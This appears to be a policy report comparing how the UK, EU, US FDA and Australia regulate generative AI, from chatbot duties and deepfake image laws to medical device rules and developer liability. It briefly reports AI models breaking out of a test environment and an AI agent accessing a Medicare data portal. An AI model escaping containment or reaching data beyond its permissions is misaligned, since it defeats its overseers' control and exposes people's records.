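On 16 February 2026 the British government promised to bring chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 then gave the government the power to amend the Online Safety Act through regulations, which is quicker than passing another Act but gives Parliament less opportunity to change the details.

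The consultation on how to use that power opened on 8 December 2026 and closes on 26 January 2027. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking only how to close the gap, and propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) describes a plan that covers chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act for a user. Providers would have to assess how likely their service is to produce illegal content and reduce that likelihood. Ofcom could fine those that failed to up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

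The government's reason for the change is that two chatbots can pose a similar risk but have different protections only because one of them searches the internet. It intends to lay the regulations before Parliament in 2027. The duties would still cover only illegal content, so a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager for months could meet all of them.

Before the Grok incident, Australia's standard for "designated internet services", in force since December 2024, already had a separate class for high-impact generative AI services. Whether a service belongs to this class depends on what users could make with it, including child sexual abuse material. Users don't have to share content, and the service doesn't have to search the web. An image generator can therefore belong to the class even if it wasn't built for abuse.

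### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act has a problem similar to Britain's, because lawmakers wrote it for platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, which brought it under the Act's strictest rules. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated this way, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

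Those rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. OpenAI had reported passing that number, and it was given four months, until the end of December, to comply. It must assess and reduce the risks that its service will spread illegal content or harm minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections or public security.

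This list is much broader than the four risks that the AI Act's code of practice makes it compulsory to consider for the most capable models. Emotional dependence fits easily under mental well-being. The laws' duties also depend on different thresholds: the computing that went into a model under the AI Act, and the number of people using the service under the Digital Services Act. The number of users is a better guide to how many people a fault could hurt.

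But the number of users is a poor measure of the harm from sexual images, since a tool with a few thousand users can still be used to humiliate everyone in a school. Mai and colleagues cite a report that websites that digitally undress people in photos together draw over 40 million visitors a month. Even if all those visitors were in the EU, each site would probably fall far below the threshold. An image generator that doesn't search the web would also be hard to classify as a search engine, however popular it became.

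### A photo editor that nobody built for abuse

Ordinary tools are the difficult case for all these laws. For example, a photo editor used for holiday snaps and product pictures could have a model that makes sexual images of people if a user words the request cleverly, even though its developers never intended this. The laws differ in how they would treat such an editor.

| Rule | What decides | Result for the photo editor |
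|---|---|---|
| England's offences on image generators | The intention behind the tool | Not covered |
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | What the service lets users do | Covered if users can undress a real person without much skill |
| EU ban | Purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | Legal if the safeguards are good enough |
| Australia's standard | What users could make with it | May fall in the high-impact class |
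| UK proposal | Whether the service is in the new category | Must assess and reduce the risk |
| Offences by users | Making or sharing the image | The editor stays legal and the user is liable |

A ban based on intention protects legitimate software, but it misses many of the tools used to make these images. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that people often make them with general-purpose models and tools. A seller can also hide an undressing app's purpose by calling it a photo editor. Texas's ban is narrower still, covering only systems intended solely to produce such material, so a seller might escape it by adding one innocent feature. Mai and colleagues know of no prosecutions yet under the English or American laws on generators. They expect courts to rely on evidence such as advertising, file names and saved prompts, which may not exist.

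The EU's version avoids the question of intention by focusing on safeguards, but someone then has to decide how good they must be. If users of the photo editor make 100,000 abusive requests a month and its filter stops 99 per cent, 1,000 still succeed. The AI Act doesn't specify whether that counts as reliable prevention. Abusive requests can also be hard to detect. Three quarters of the cases in the Delft study combined two or more kinds of edit, and a change of pose or fabric can look like ordinary retouching when viewed apart from the rest of the conversation. A filter strict enough to catch them all would probably also block legitimate edits, such as those for a swimwear shop.

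Testing the filter also creates a legal problem. Showing that fewer than one abusive request in 1,000 succeeds takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, as it did for the hospital's summaries, and any failure produces a picture the law forbids. With child sexual abuse material, the tester could be committing a crime. The Crime and Policing Act lets the British government authorise organisations to run such tests, but Mai and colleagues report that the scheme is not yet operating, and the United States has no equivalent. Researchers have partly avoided the problem by feeding random noise through a model and examining its internal activity, without producing a picture, to identify add-ons trained for abuse. This may help a website screen uploads, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary editor's filter fails.

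Risk assessment suits the photo editor better than a ban because the regulator doesn't have to decide what the editor is for. The provider has to look for dangers before launch, and can start with measures that need no illegal test images, such as refusing to alter clothing in photos of real people. The weakness is that providers assess their own products. X already had to assess risks under both British and EU law when xAI added image editing to Grok, and it was easy to foresee that users would upload photos of strangers. Extending the same duty to more services will achieve little unless Ofcom checks the assessments and acts quickly on bad ones.

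X emphasized users' responsibility, with a spokesperson telling TechSpot that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. This position has some merit, because the person who makes the request usually knows that the subject hasn't agreed, while the photo editor's provider may not. The abuse is also fairly concentrated. The 1,526 confirmed cases in the Delft study came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. X could have stopped those nine by suspending their accounts, but most of the others appeared only once, so suspending them after their first offence would have come too late for their victims.

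Punishment is also slow compared with the technology. US federal law makes it a crime to distribute such images, but not to create or possess them if they show adults, and it gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts Grok's output at the height of the incident at about 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, Grok would have made about 547,000 more during the 48 hours allowed for removing one.

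The evidence on whether such laws deter people is discouraging but limited. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) looked at three websites after the US House of Representatives passed the federal law and a large deepfake site closed soon afterwards. Production held up, but the study couldn't separate the effects of the two events, and a vote in Congress is a weak test of what prosecutions would do. Some users also misunderstand the law. In August 2025, one 4chan commenter quoted in *It Takes a Forum* thought AI pornography of celebrities was still legal in the UK, although sharing intimate images without consent, real or synthetic, was already an offence in England.

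Users who run an open model on their own computers are the hardest for the law to reach. With a small add-on file trained on a few photos of one person, they can adapt a general model to produce images of that person. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found 35,000 such model variants on public websites. The EU's ban could apply to whoever supplies the model, but only if adding the file is not a "significant technical modification", which is unclear. Ofcom can't ask for a risk assessment because no company is running a service. The user may be committing a crime, but the police will probably learn of it only if the picture is shared or leaked, or if they seize the computer for another reason.

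## Medical uses: how the US Food and Drug Administration treats open-ended systems

American law on medical devices starts from what a product is for, a question that a risk assessment of a photo editor can leave open. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease. The intended use also largely determines what the maker has to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices.

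### How software becomes a medical device

eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what the company says, how it designed the product and how it distributes it. An app with a "not medical advice" disclaimer in its terms could therefore still be a medical device if the company advertises it as relieving depression.

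The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers, describes a spectrum of oversight. Software that handles a hospital's paperwork or encourages healthy living, with no link to a disease, is probably not a medical device. A tool that sends reminders to patients with a chronic illness may be one, but the FDA generally doesn't enforce the rules for such low-risk products. It does regulate software that analyses a particular patient's details and recommends a diagnosis or treatment.

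The maker of a regulated device must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. High-risk devices need full premarket approval. For a less risky device, the maker can show that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, or use a route called De Novo if no such device exists. The FDA expects makers of generative products to have trouble showing equivalence, because the technology can raise new safety questions even when the intended use is the same.

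The FDA's test differs from the others that regulators apply to generative AI because it requires effectiveness. A depression app that was harmless but didn't help patients would fail it, whereas China's pass rate depends only on how often a system gives bad answers.

### Two products on one model

Suppose two companies license the same base model. One sells a general chatbot and the other an app to treat depression. A user of each product types, "I've been sad for weeks and can't sleep. Am I depressed, and should I stop taking my tablets?" The two products might give identical answers.

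The FDA regulates an app as a medical device when its maker sells it to treat a disease. It generally doesn't regulate chatbots sold for general use, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the agency's purview. A base model usually isn't a device either, since its developer didn't make it for a medical purpose. The app's maker may therefore have to run clinical trials, while a general-use chatbot can answer the same medical questions for millions of people without any.

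This gives companies a reason to make vaguer claims. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Slingshot AI, for example, markets Ash, an app for stress and relationship problems, as a wellness product. A company psychologist told an FDA meeting in 2025 that the app was low-risk under existing guidance and repeatedly told users it couldn't diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, objected that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. The company's claims don't change when that happens, so a test based on them won't detect it.

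The FDA still has good reasons to rely on intended use. If it regulated every product that could give a medical answer, it would have to regulate search engines too. A general chatbot also makes no specific medical claim that a trial could test. China's standard similarly treats medical services more strictly than ordinary chatbots.

Generative AI causes a further problem, because a product's output can go beyond its intended use. The FDA gives the example of a tool that summarises a patient's conversation with a doctor. Adding a diagnosis that nobody mentioned could make the tool a regulated device. Another example is an app that looks up published interactions between herbs and drugs, which is normally a low-risk product. A generative version might tell the user to take a different combination.

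### The advice of November 2024

The FDA took these problems to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts whose advice isn't binding. At the committee's first meeting, on 20 and 21 November 2024, the agency asked what evidence it should want before sale, how companies should control the risks and what they should monitor afterwards.

The committee recommended that companies report hallucination rates, the severity of errors, the repeatability of results and the outcome of stress tests, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024). Other measures would depend on the intended use, so a diagnostic device would need to report its sensitivity (the share of ill people it correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears).

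Base models were harder to deal with because device makers, like suppliers of school software, have little control over them. The committee wanted companies to provide what information they could about the training data and to state whether the model was "locked", meaning it doesn't change in use. At the time, the FDA had never authorised an AI device with an unlocked model.

The committee also saw promise in predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer get agreement to updates in advance. These plans suit changes the manufacturer makes itself, but are less helpful if the base model's developer changes the model without warning.

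Before selling a device, companies would submit their plans for monitoring it. The committee suggested a limited early release, automated checks for hallucinations and declining performance, and records of how often health professionals correct the device. It considered a trained human overseer essential but said that training clinicians wouldn't be enough to ensure safety.

### An AI therapist on prescription

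On 6 November 2025 the committee considered a hypothetical app much like the one above. It used a language model to imitate conversation with a therapist, and a doctor would prescribe it to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. The FDA then asked about versions with less supervision and for younger patients. The minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), record these views:

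| Version | Committee's view |
|---|---|
| Prescription app for adults with diagnosed depression | Could improve access, but needs strong trials, crisis procedures and monitoring |
| Sold over the counter to people with a diagnosis | Conceivable only for mild cases, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Diagnoses and treats depression without a clinician | Substantially riskier, because current systems can't reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts |
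| Does the same for several conditions | The highest risk |
| For children and adolescents | Needs much stronger evidence; strong discomfort with over-the-counter or autonomous use |

For the prescription version, the committee wanted trials to measure daily functioning as well as symptoms and to count the crises the app missed. It also wanted a better comparison group than people on a waiting list. They get no treatment, so doing better than they do doesn't show that an app is as good as other care. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that a doctor should first check for physical causes and agree with the patient on a plan in case the symptoms get worse.

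The best-known trial of such an app can't show how safe the app would be without staff supervision, which is the weakness that concerned the committee. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among those using Therabot, and by 2.6 points among those on a waiting list. This is encouraging evidence of a benefit, but Jacobson told the committee that staff had read all the messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary.

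Jacobson nevertheless warned the FDA against rigid rules that tie each app to one diagnosis or require a prescription, because many patients have several conditions at once and people already use general chatbots that nobody has tested for therapy. The committee was more cautious, and its table shows risk rising with each step that Jacobson's approach might make easier.

Speakers also disagreed about monitoring. Two from MIT argued that generative tools change too often for a single review to be enough, and that independent researchers should be able to test them continuously. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, replied that the FDA must examine the danger posed by a tool's changing behaviour before the tool is sold. He also feared that companies would use an authorisation to protect themselves from claims by people they had harmed.

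Monitoring alone is a weak safeguard, as an invented example shows. Suppose a therapy app misses 1 per cent of messages that signal a crisis, and an update to its base model raises that to 2 per cent. Among 800 such messages, the company would expect 8 misses before the update and 16 after it. If it investigates whenever it finds 14 or more, it will raise a false alarm about 3 per cent of the time and catch the doubling about 73 per cent of the time. An app that receives 50 crisis messages a week would need 16 weeks to collect 800. The company would also need people to read conversations that the app hadn't flagged, because the misses would be among them.

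The committee's chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on general-purpose chatbots, but several speakers raised them. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, who study AI and psychology, presented evidence that such chatbots can reinforce delusions. A patient group asked the FDA to regulate companion chatbots as devices.

### Looser guidance and an open consultation

The FDA next loosened its rules in related areas. On 6 January 2026 it revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products and on clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. The agency's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI. The FDA also issued both without asking for public comment, which they call unusual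 for changes of this size.

Intended use still matters after the revisions. A wellness product can come under FDA oversight if its marketing refers to a disease or its functions suggest clinical decision-making, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. Decision support software can be exempt from device regulation only if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* warns that the more the software is a "black box", the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a device. A language model can cite medical papers, but a doctor who reads them still won't know how the model reached its answer. The exemption doesn't cover the depression app, because the app gives its recommendations to patients.

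On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The agency would rate risk on two scales, one for how far the software moves from giving information to acting by itself and one for how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. An app that explains a breathing exercise would rank low on both, while one that changed a patient's medication would rank high. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency did not explain how much evidence each level of risk would require. The FDA also left open which generative products count as devices, so it is unclear whether the scales would apply to a general chatbot.

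The most original proposal was to assess a device somewhat as the medical profession assesses doctors, through exams, supervision and public reporting. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA proposed this because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The comparison with doctors is limited because a device can change suddenly when a supplier issues an update.

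The FDA proposed voluntary master files for licensed base models. A model's developer would give confidential information to the agency and could permit device makers to refer to it in their applications. This would help the maker of a depression app only if the model's developer chose to take part, and the app's maker would still have to evaluate the finished product.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas. The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

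By early September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. A few generative AI devices had received breakthrough designation, including tools that draft chest X-ray reports. This status speeds up development and review but doesn't permit sale.

A pilot scheme called TEMPO lets some patients use such products before authorisation. It exempts participating companies from the premarket requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice. The scheme could produce the evidence on ordinary use that the Therabot trial lacked, but while companies collect it, patients are less certain that the products are safe and effective.

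### The World Health Organization's advice

The World Health Organization (WHO) has gone further than the FDA in asking regulators to look at the models themselves. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle several kinds of data such as text and images, makes more than 40 nonbinding recommendations. The WHO recommends that governments assign a regulator to approve models and applications intended for health care, and that they require independent audits, with published results, once a model is in large-scale use. It also recommends that developers design models for well-defined tasks and involve patients and health professionals from an early stage.

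WHO's approval step, like American device law, applies to products "intended" for health care, so it has the same gap. WHO's audits could cover more because they depend on the scale of use. But its request for well-defined tasks is hard to reconcile with a model whose commercial appeal is its wide range of uses.

### What the model knows and what its users learn

An exam for medical AI would have to include the people who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

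| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure, partly because they often left out important details, which the models had received in full when tested alone. The models also sometimes included the right condition among several suggestions, but the user didn't pick it.

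The models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic and describe it worse. But the gap of about 60 percentage points in naming conditions is too large to dismiss, and Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted it. A company could therefore report an excellent exam score for a device that leaves its users no better informed.

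The FDA could ask the maker of the depression app for a trial with real patients. It currently makes no such demand of the general chatbot's maker, although the people in this experiment were using that kind of product.

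## Whether generative AI needs rules of its own

The FDA regulates a depression app but generally not the language model inside it. Wang and colleagues think most AI law should likewise target what people use a system for and the results of that use. Others argue that a model's developer must have some duties regardless of how the model is used. Until July 2026, the Australian government held that existing consumer, product and sector laws could handle most of the problem.

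### The case for regulating uses

Wang and colleagues start from four differences between general-purpose and task-specific AI.

- **Adaptability.** Task-specific systems mostly help people make decisions, so a hiring tool and a credit score raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, and one law can address both. The uses of a general-purpose model have much less in common. A children's story may contain unsuitable material, a legal draft may cite invented cases, and generated code may have security flaws.
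- **Difficulty of evaluation.** Fine-tuning and prompting can change a model's behaviour unpredictably, so a test of the base model may say little about the finished product. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have made developers assess a model's potential for critical harm before releasing it.
- **New legal concerns.** A model's output can copy a protected work, defame someone or imitate a real person's voice in a fraud. Each problem has its own body of law and its own specialists. Copyright lawyers argue about fair use, while biosecurity experts act on uncertain threats as a precaution, and a single AI law could sideline both.
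- **A long value chain.** The maker of a hiring tool knows what its customers will do with it, but a base model's developer can't foresee most uses. Courts usually limit liability to foreseeable harm, which is one reason telephone makers don't answer for crimes that people plan by phone.

They conclude from this that rules aimed at models tend to be broad but "shallow". A rule that covers every use of a model can depend only on what those uses share, which is mostly technical, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Such a rule covers many products without addressing the particular problems of any of them. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which sets duties on documentation and copyright, is an example.

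Technical triggers also invite workarounds. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targets one method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may be just as risky. A shop could similarly avoid a law on generative AI by replacing its chatbot with a program that picks from prewritten answers, even though a customer misled by a prewritten answer would lose just as much money.

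One proposed alternative is to look at the whole "risk chain", the steps that lead from an intention to a harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs an idea, a genetic design, a live organism, and a way to grow, test and spread it. Regulators would identify the barriers at each step, work out which existing laws rely on them, and ask which barriers AI weakens. Removing dangerous methods from published papers could fail as a safeguard if a model can reconstruct them. Controls on laboratories and biological materials would probably remain more effective, so a government could strengthen those as well as restricting the model.

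Wang and colleagues accept technology-specific rules as a last resort, only when rules on uses can't practically deal with the risk, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They mention filters that stop image generators from making intimate pictures of real people as a possible case. They think catastrophic risks may justify action before any harm occurs, and they say developers should not escape responsibility for what happens downstream. They therefore disagree with supporters of model rules mostly about how many such rules there should be.

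### The case for duties on developers

Some hazards arise before anyone has chosen a use for a model. The Berkeley standards profile by Barrett and colleagues covers research models that a developer never plans to release, because people inside the company could still misuse them. OpenAI's models were also at this early stage when they broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026, so a rule about medical or financial uses would not have applied.

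Barrett and colleagues assign each task to the company that has the information and ability to do it, especially if it has much more of either than the others. The developer tests for dangerous capabilities, looks for foreseeable misuse and tells other companies about the model's limits. A company that builds a product on the model manages that product's risks, asks for any information it lacks and reports serious flaws to the developer. If it fine-tunes the model substantially, it should also consider following parts of the guidance for developers.

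This division avoids a lot of duplicated work. If 5,000 shops used one model and each paid $20,000 to test whether it could help with cyberattacks, they would spend $100 million to learn roughly the same thing. Most shops couldn't run such a test anyway. A flaw in the base model could also appear in all 5,000 products, and a regulator that inspects one shop at a time might miss the common cause.

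The profile is voluntary, but members of the Berkeley team argue in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems* that standards for developers should be mandatory and that regulators should have the powers and money to enforce them.

There is also an economic argument that regulating only downstream companies can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general system and a specialist firm that adapts it. The example below applies the simplest version of that model to invented numbers.

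Suppose each point on a safety scale brings in $2 million, which the two companies split equally. Reaching a score of *x* costs the developer $*x*² million, and the specialist pays the square of whatever it adds. Without regulation, each company contributes half a point, because any further improvement would cost it more than it earned. The product scores 1, and the developer makes

1 − 0.5² = $0.75 million.

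A regulator now requires the specialist to deliver a product that scores at least 0.8, and requires nothing of the developer. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist must supply the whole 0.8, but it still makes a small profit, so it stays in business. The developer gets $0.8 million without spending anything, which is more than before, while the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.8. Requiring the developer to contribute at least 0.5 would bring the score back to 1.

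The effect occurs only if the rule is weak. In this example, a minimum of 1.2 for the specialist would raise safety even with no rule for the developer. The model assumes that customers pay for safety and that a single number can measure it. It shows how the harm could happen, but Laufer and colleagues did not test it on real companies, so it doesn't measure how often the harm occurs.

Rules that apply only to a model's original developer also leave a gap, because other companies can modify the model and make it more dangerous. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out that a company can do this without meaning to, for instance by improving a legitimate skill that criminals can also use. The company may know too little about the base model to notice, and the original developer can't predict every modification. Williams and colleagues expect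 that governments will need to require original developers to limit these risks. For the many companies that modify models, they recommend voluntary guidance, with binding duties only for those that could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

### The case for existing law

The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found that the country's general consumer law was mostly well suited to AI. That law bans misleading conduct by businesses whatever technology they use, and a business can break it even when it acts honestly and reasonably. Some businesses worried that this was too harsh, given that AI systems sometimes invent things. The Treasury saw no reason to change the rule, because businesses are responsible for making sure their tools are fit for purpose.

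The Treasury also did not accept that complicated supply chains made AI different from other products. A caravan also contains parts from many companies, and the buyer can still go to the seller for a refund. The review found no evidence that Australia needed a mandatory safety standard for AI products.

It did find some uncertainties. Manufacturers are liable for safety defects in goods but not in services, and it can be hard to tell whether an AI product is a good or a service. Courts had not yet applied the defect rules to psychological harm. A teenager who became dependent on a companion chatbot might therefore have a weak claim, especially without a recognised psychiatric illness.

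IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reports that in December 2025 a national plan dropped the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that Australian ministers had been considering. But by July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was promising national AI standards, with legislation expected in early 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The government also planned a "digital duty of care" that would require AI companies to address potential harms in advance.

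This reversal is only modest evidence against relying on existing law, because much of the July speech concerned data centres' use of power and water, and copyright, which the Treasury's review had not tried to settle. The duty of care is stronger evidence, because it would apply before anyone has suffered a loss.

### A shop's assistant gives bad advice

An invented Australian case shows how the three approaches differ. A developer sells access to a general-purpose model. A software firm fine-tunes the model on appliance manuals and rents the resulting assistant to shops for A$1,000 a month. A kitchen shop puts the assistant on its website, where a customer asks whether an induction cooktop will work with ordinary kitchen wiring. The assistant says yes. That was true of last year's version, but the one now on sale needs a new circuit, and the customer has to pay an electrician A$1,800.

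| Company | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model often gives a confident answer when it lacks the facts | Train the model to admit ignorance more often, and warn the software firm |
| Software firm | The manuals were a year old | Make the assistant check a current manual or decline to answer |
| Shop | Which version it sold and what wiring it needed | Supply the new manual, check sample answers, or send wiring questions to staff |

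The shop and the software firm could have prevented this mistake most easily. The developer could have made such mistakes rarer, but it had no reason to know about this cooktop.

Under Wang and colleagues' approach, a regulator setting rules for product advice would look at every step between the answer and the bill. The electrician's wiring check is already one barrier, which prevents a fire but comes too late to save the customer money. The regulator might therefore require shops to confirm electrical requirements before taking payment, whether the advice comes from a chatbot or a salesperson.

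Duties on developers would require the first company to measure how often its model invents product details and to pass on the results. The software firm would then follow Barrett and colleagues and test its own version and the shop's intended use. These steps could reduce errors in thousands of shops, but they wouldn't get this customer's A$1,800 back.

Existing law is best at handling cases where a shop's chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer. The shop is liable for misleading the customer even if it didn't know the answer was wrong. The Treasury discusses a very similar case, involving a A$1,000 chatbot subscription, in which the shop can seek a remedy from its supplier if the fault made the chatbot unfit for purpose.

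The software firm would find it harder to pass the cost on to the model's developer. The consumer guarantees generally cover business purchases below A$100,000, so a large contract between the two could fall outside them. The firm would also have to show that the fault came from the original model. In American law, as Wang and colleagues explain, a component's supplier is liable if the component is defective, if integration makes it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. Fine-tuning changes the component, so a court can't easily separate the developer's work from the software firm's. The court could ask the original model the customer's question, but getting the same wrong answer wouldn't prove that the old manuals played no part.

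Existing law also depends on customers noticing the mistake and pursuing it. In a 2023 Australian survey that the Treasury cites, 31 per cent of consumers who had taken action over a recent problem had yet to resolve it. A customer who wants damages must prove that the bad advice caused the loss, which is easy when the loss is an electrician's bill but harder when the advice was a poor recommendation.

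The case for separate rules is stronger if someone uses the same AI shopping assistant to write software that attacks a hospital. The shop knows nothing about cyberattacks. The hospital has never bought anything from the shop, so consumer law offers it little, and no rule on retail advice would have helped. The model's developer is the company best able to find out in advance what the model can do and make it harder to misuse.

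### After the weights are public

These responsibilities shift when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. If the software firm had used such a model, the developer might not know that the firm or the shop existed. The developer could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't update or withdraw the copies already on other people's computers. Barrett and colleagues note that the same is true after a model's weights leak.

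One proposal is to release models in stages. A developer would first offer the model through a service it controls, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm appeared over a sufficient period. The most capable models would need the longest wait. This lets the developer find problems while it can still fix them, although people may behave differently once they can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning.

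Open weights also have safety advantages. Outside researchers can examine the model closely, and a deployer can keep using a version it has tested, without the risk that an update will change the model's behaviour. Barrett and colleagues reply that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as writing better documentation or releasing smaller models. Those alternatives wouldn't be enough for a hospital that needs to run a highly capable model on its own computers to keep patient records private.

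Open weights make little difference to the cooktop customer, who can still complain to the shop. The software firm would find it harder to recover anything from the developer, because the firm downloaded the model for free and may have no contract to rely on. Open weights matter far more in the hospital attack, because any duty on the developer has to take effect before release. They are therefore a good reason to test the most capable models thoroughly before release, but not to make developers liable for every later mistake.

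### Agents act as well as write

Suppose the kitchen shop lets its assistant cancel orders and issue refunds, which makes the assistant an agent. It could refund the wrong person and send a polite message accurately confirming the refund. A filter for harmful text wouldn't block the message, and labeling it as AI-written wouldn't correct the refund. Better protections would be a limit on refund size, human approval for large refunds and a way to reverse mistakes.

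The shop or the software firm decides on those protections, which is a reason to regulate uses. But the developer's training affects how readily the model goes beyond its instructions, so the developer still bears some responsibility. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes a separate profile for agents, which several contributors to the Berkeley profile helped write. They concluded that risk management centred on models is inadequate for systems that make decisions and set intermediate goals.

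In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. It says a business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The CMA also calls for testing, regular human checks and quick corrections.

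Some laws depend on what a company knew or intended, which courts usually infer from what its directors and staff knew or intended. It is less clear whose knowledge counts when software makes a decision that nobody reviewed. The Australian Treasury had no evidence in 2025 that the existing rules were unsuitable, but it accepted that they might need to be reviewed again because of AI agents.

In November 2026 the Australian government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the plan includes "significant penalties". AI companies would have to meet new mandatory safeguards to operate in the country, according to Utusan Malaysia's *Australia bakal kuat kuasa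 kawal selia wajib terhadap AI* (2026). People whose records are in such a portal may never have dealt with the company behind the agent, so consumer law is of limited use to them.

### Where "generative" is a useful boundary

A rule specific to generative AI makes most sense when the harm comes from the content being synthetic. Labelling laws are the clearest example. Rules on fake sexual images also fit, though they need further conditions to avoid covering ordinary photo editors.

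For the other harms, a different boundary would usually be more accurate. The shop should have a duty to give correct advice because it sells things. Rules for companion chatbots should depend on the emotional relationship, and rules for cyberattacks should depend on what the model can do. An agent's risk depends largely on what it has permission to do, and a program that generates no text can also empty an account if it is allowed to move money.

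If a bank fine-tunes a language model to sort loan applicants, Wang and colleagues would still call the system general-purpose AI. A law that applies based on the type of technology could then treat it differently from an ordinary classifier, even if both make the same mistakes about the same people.

The term "generative" is easy to apply. A company knows whether its product writes text or makes pictures, whereas South Korean companies have struggled to tell which systems count as high-impact. Lawmakers who want quick and wide coverage can reasonably use the term for duties that make sense for every generative product, such as labeling. They would need a narrower trigger for a duty to check wiring advice, and a trigger based on capability for a duty to test for cyberattack risks.

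## What safety tests can show about a system with no fixed task

A legal duty to test a model is only as useful as the available tests. The bank's past loans supplied both the test cases and the correct answers for its classifier, but for a general chatbot someone has to write both. Evaluators' four main methods are question banks, adversarial testing by experts, trials with users, and monitoring after release.

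### A thousand prompts without a failure

A question bank, or benchmark, is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for grading the answers. Testers can rerun it easily, so it works well for comparing two models or checking for dangers that someone has already thought of.

Suppose a company puts 1,000 independent prompts to its chatbot and finds no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

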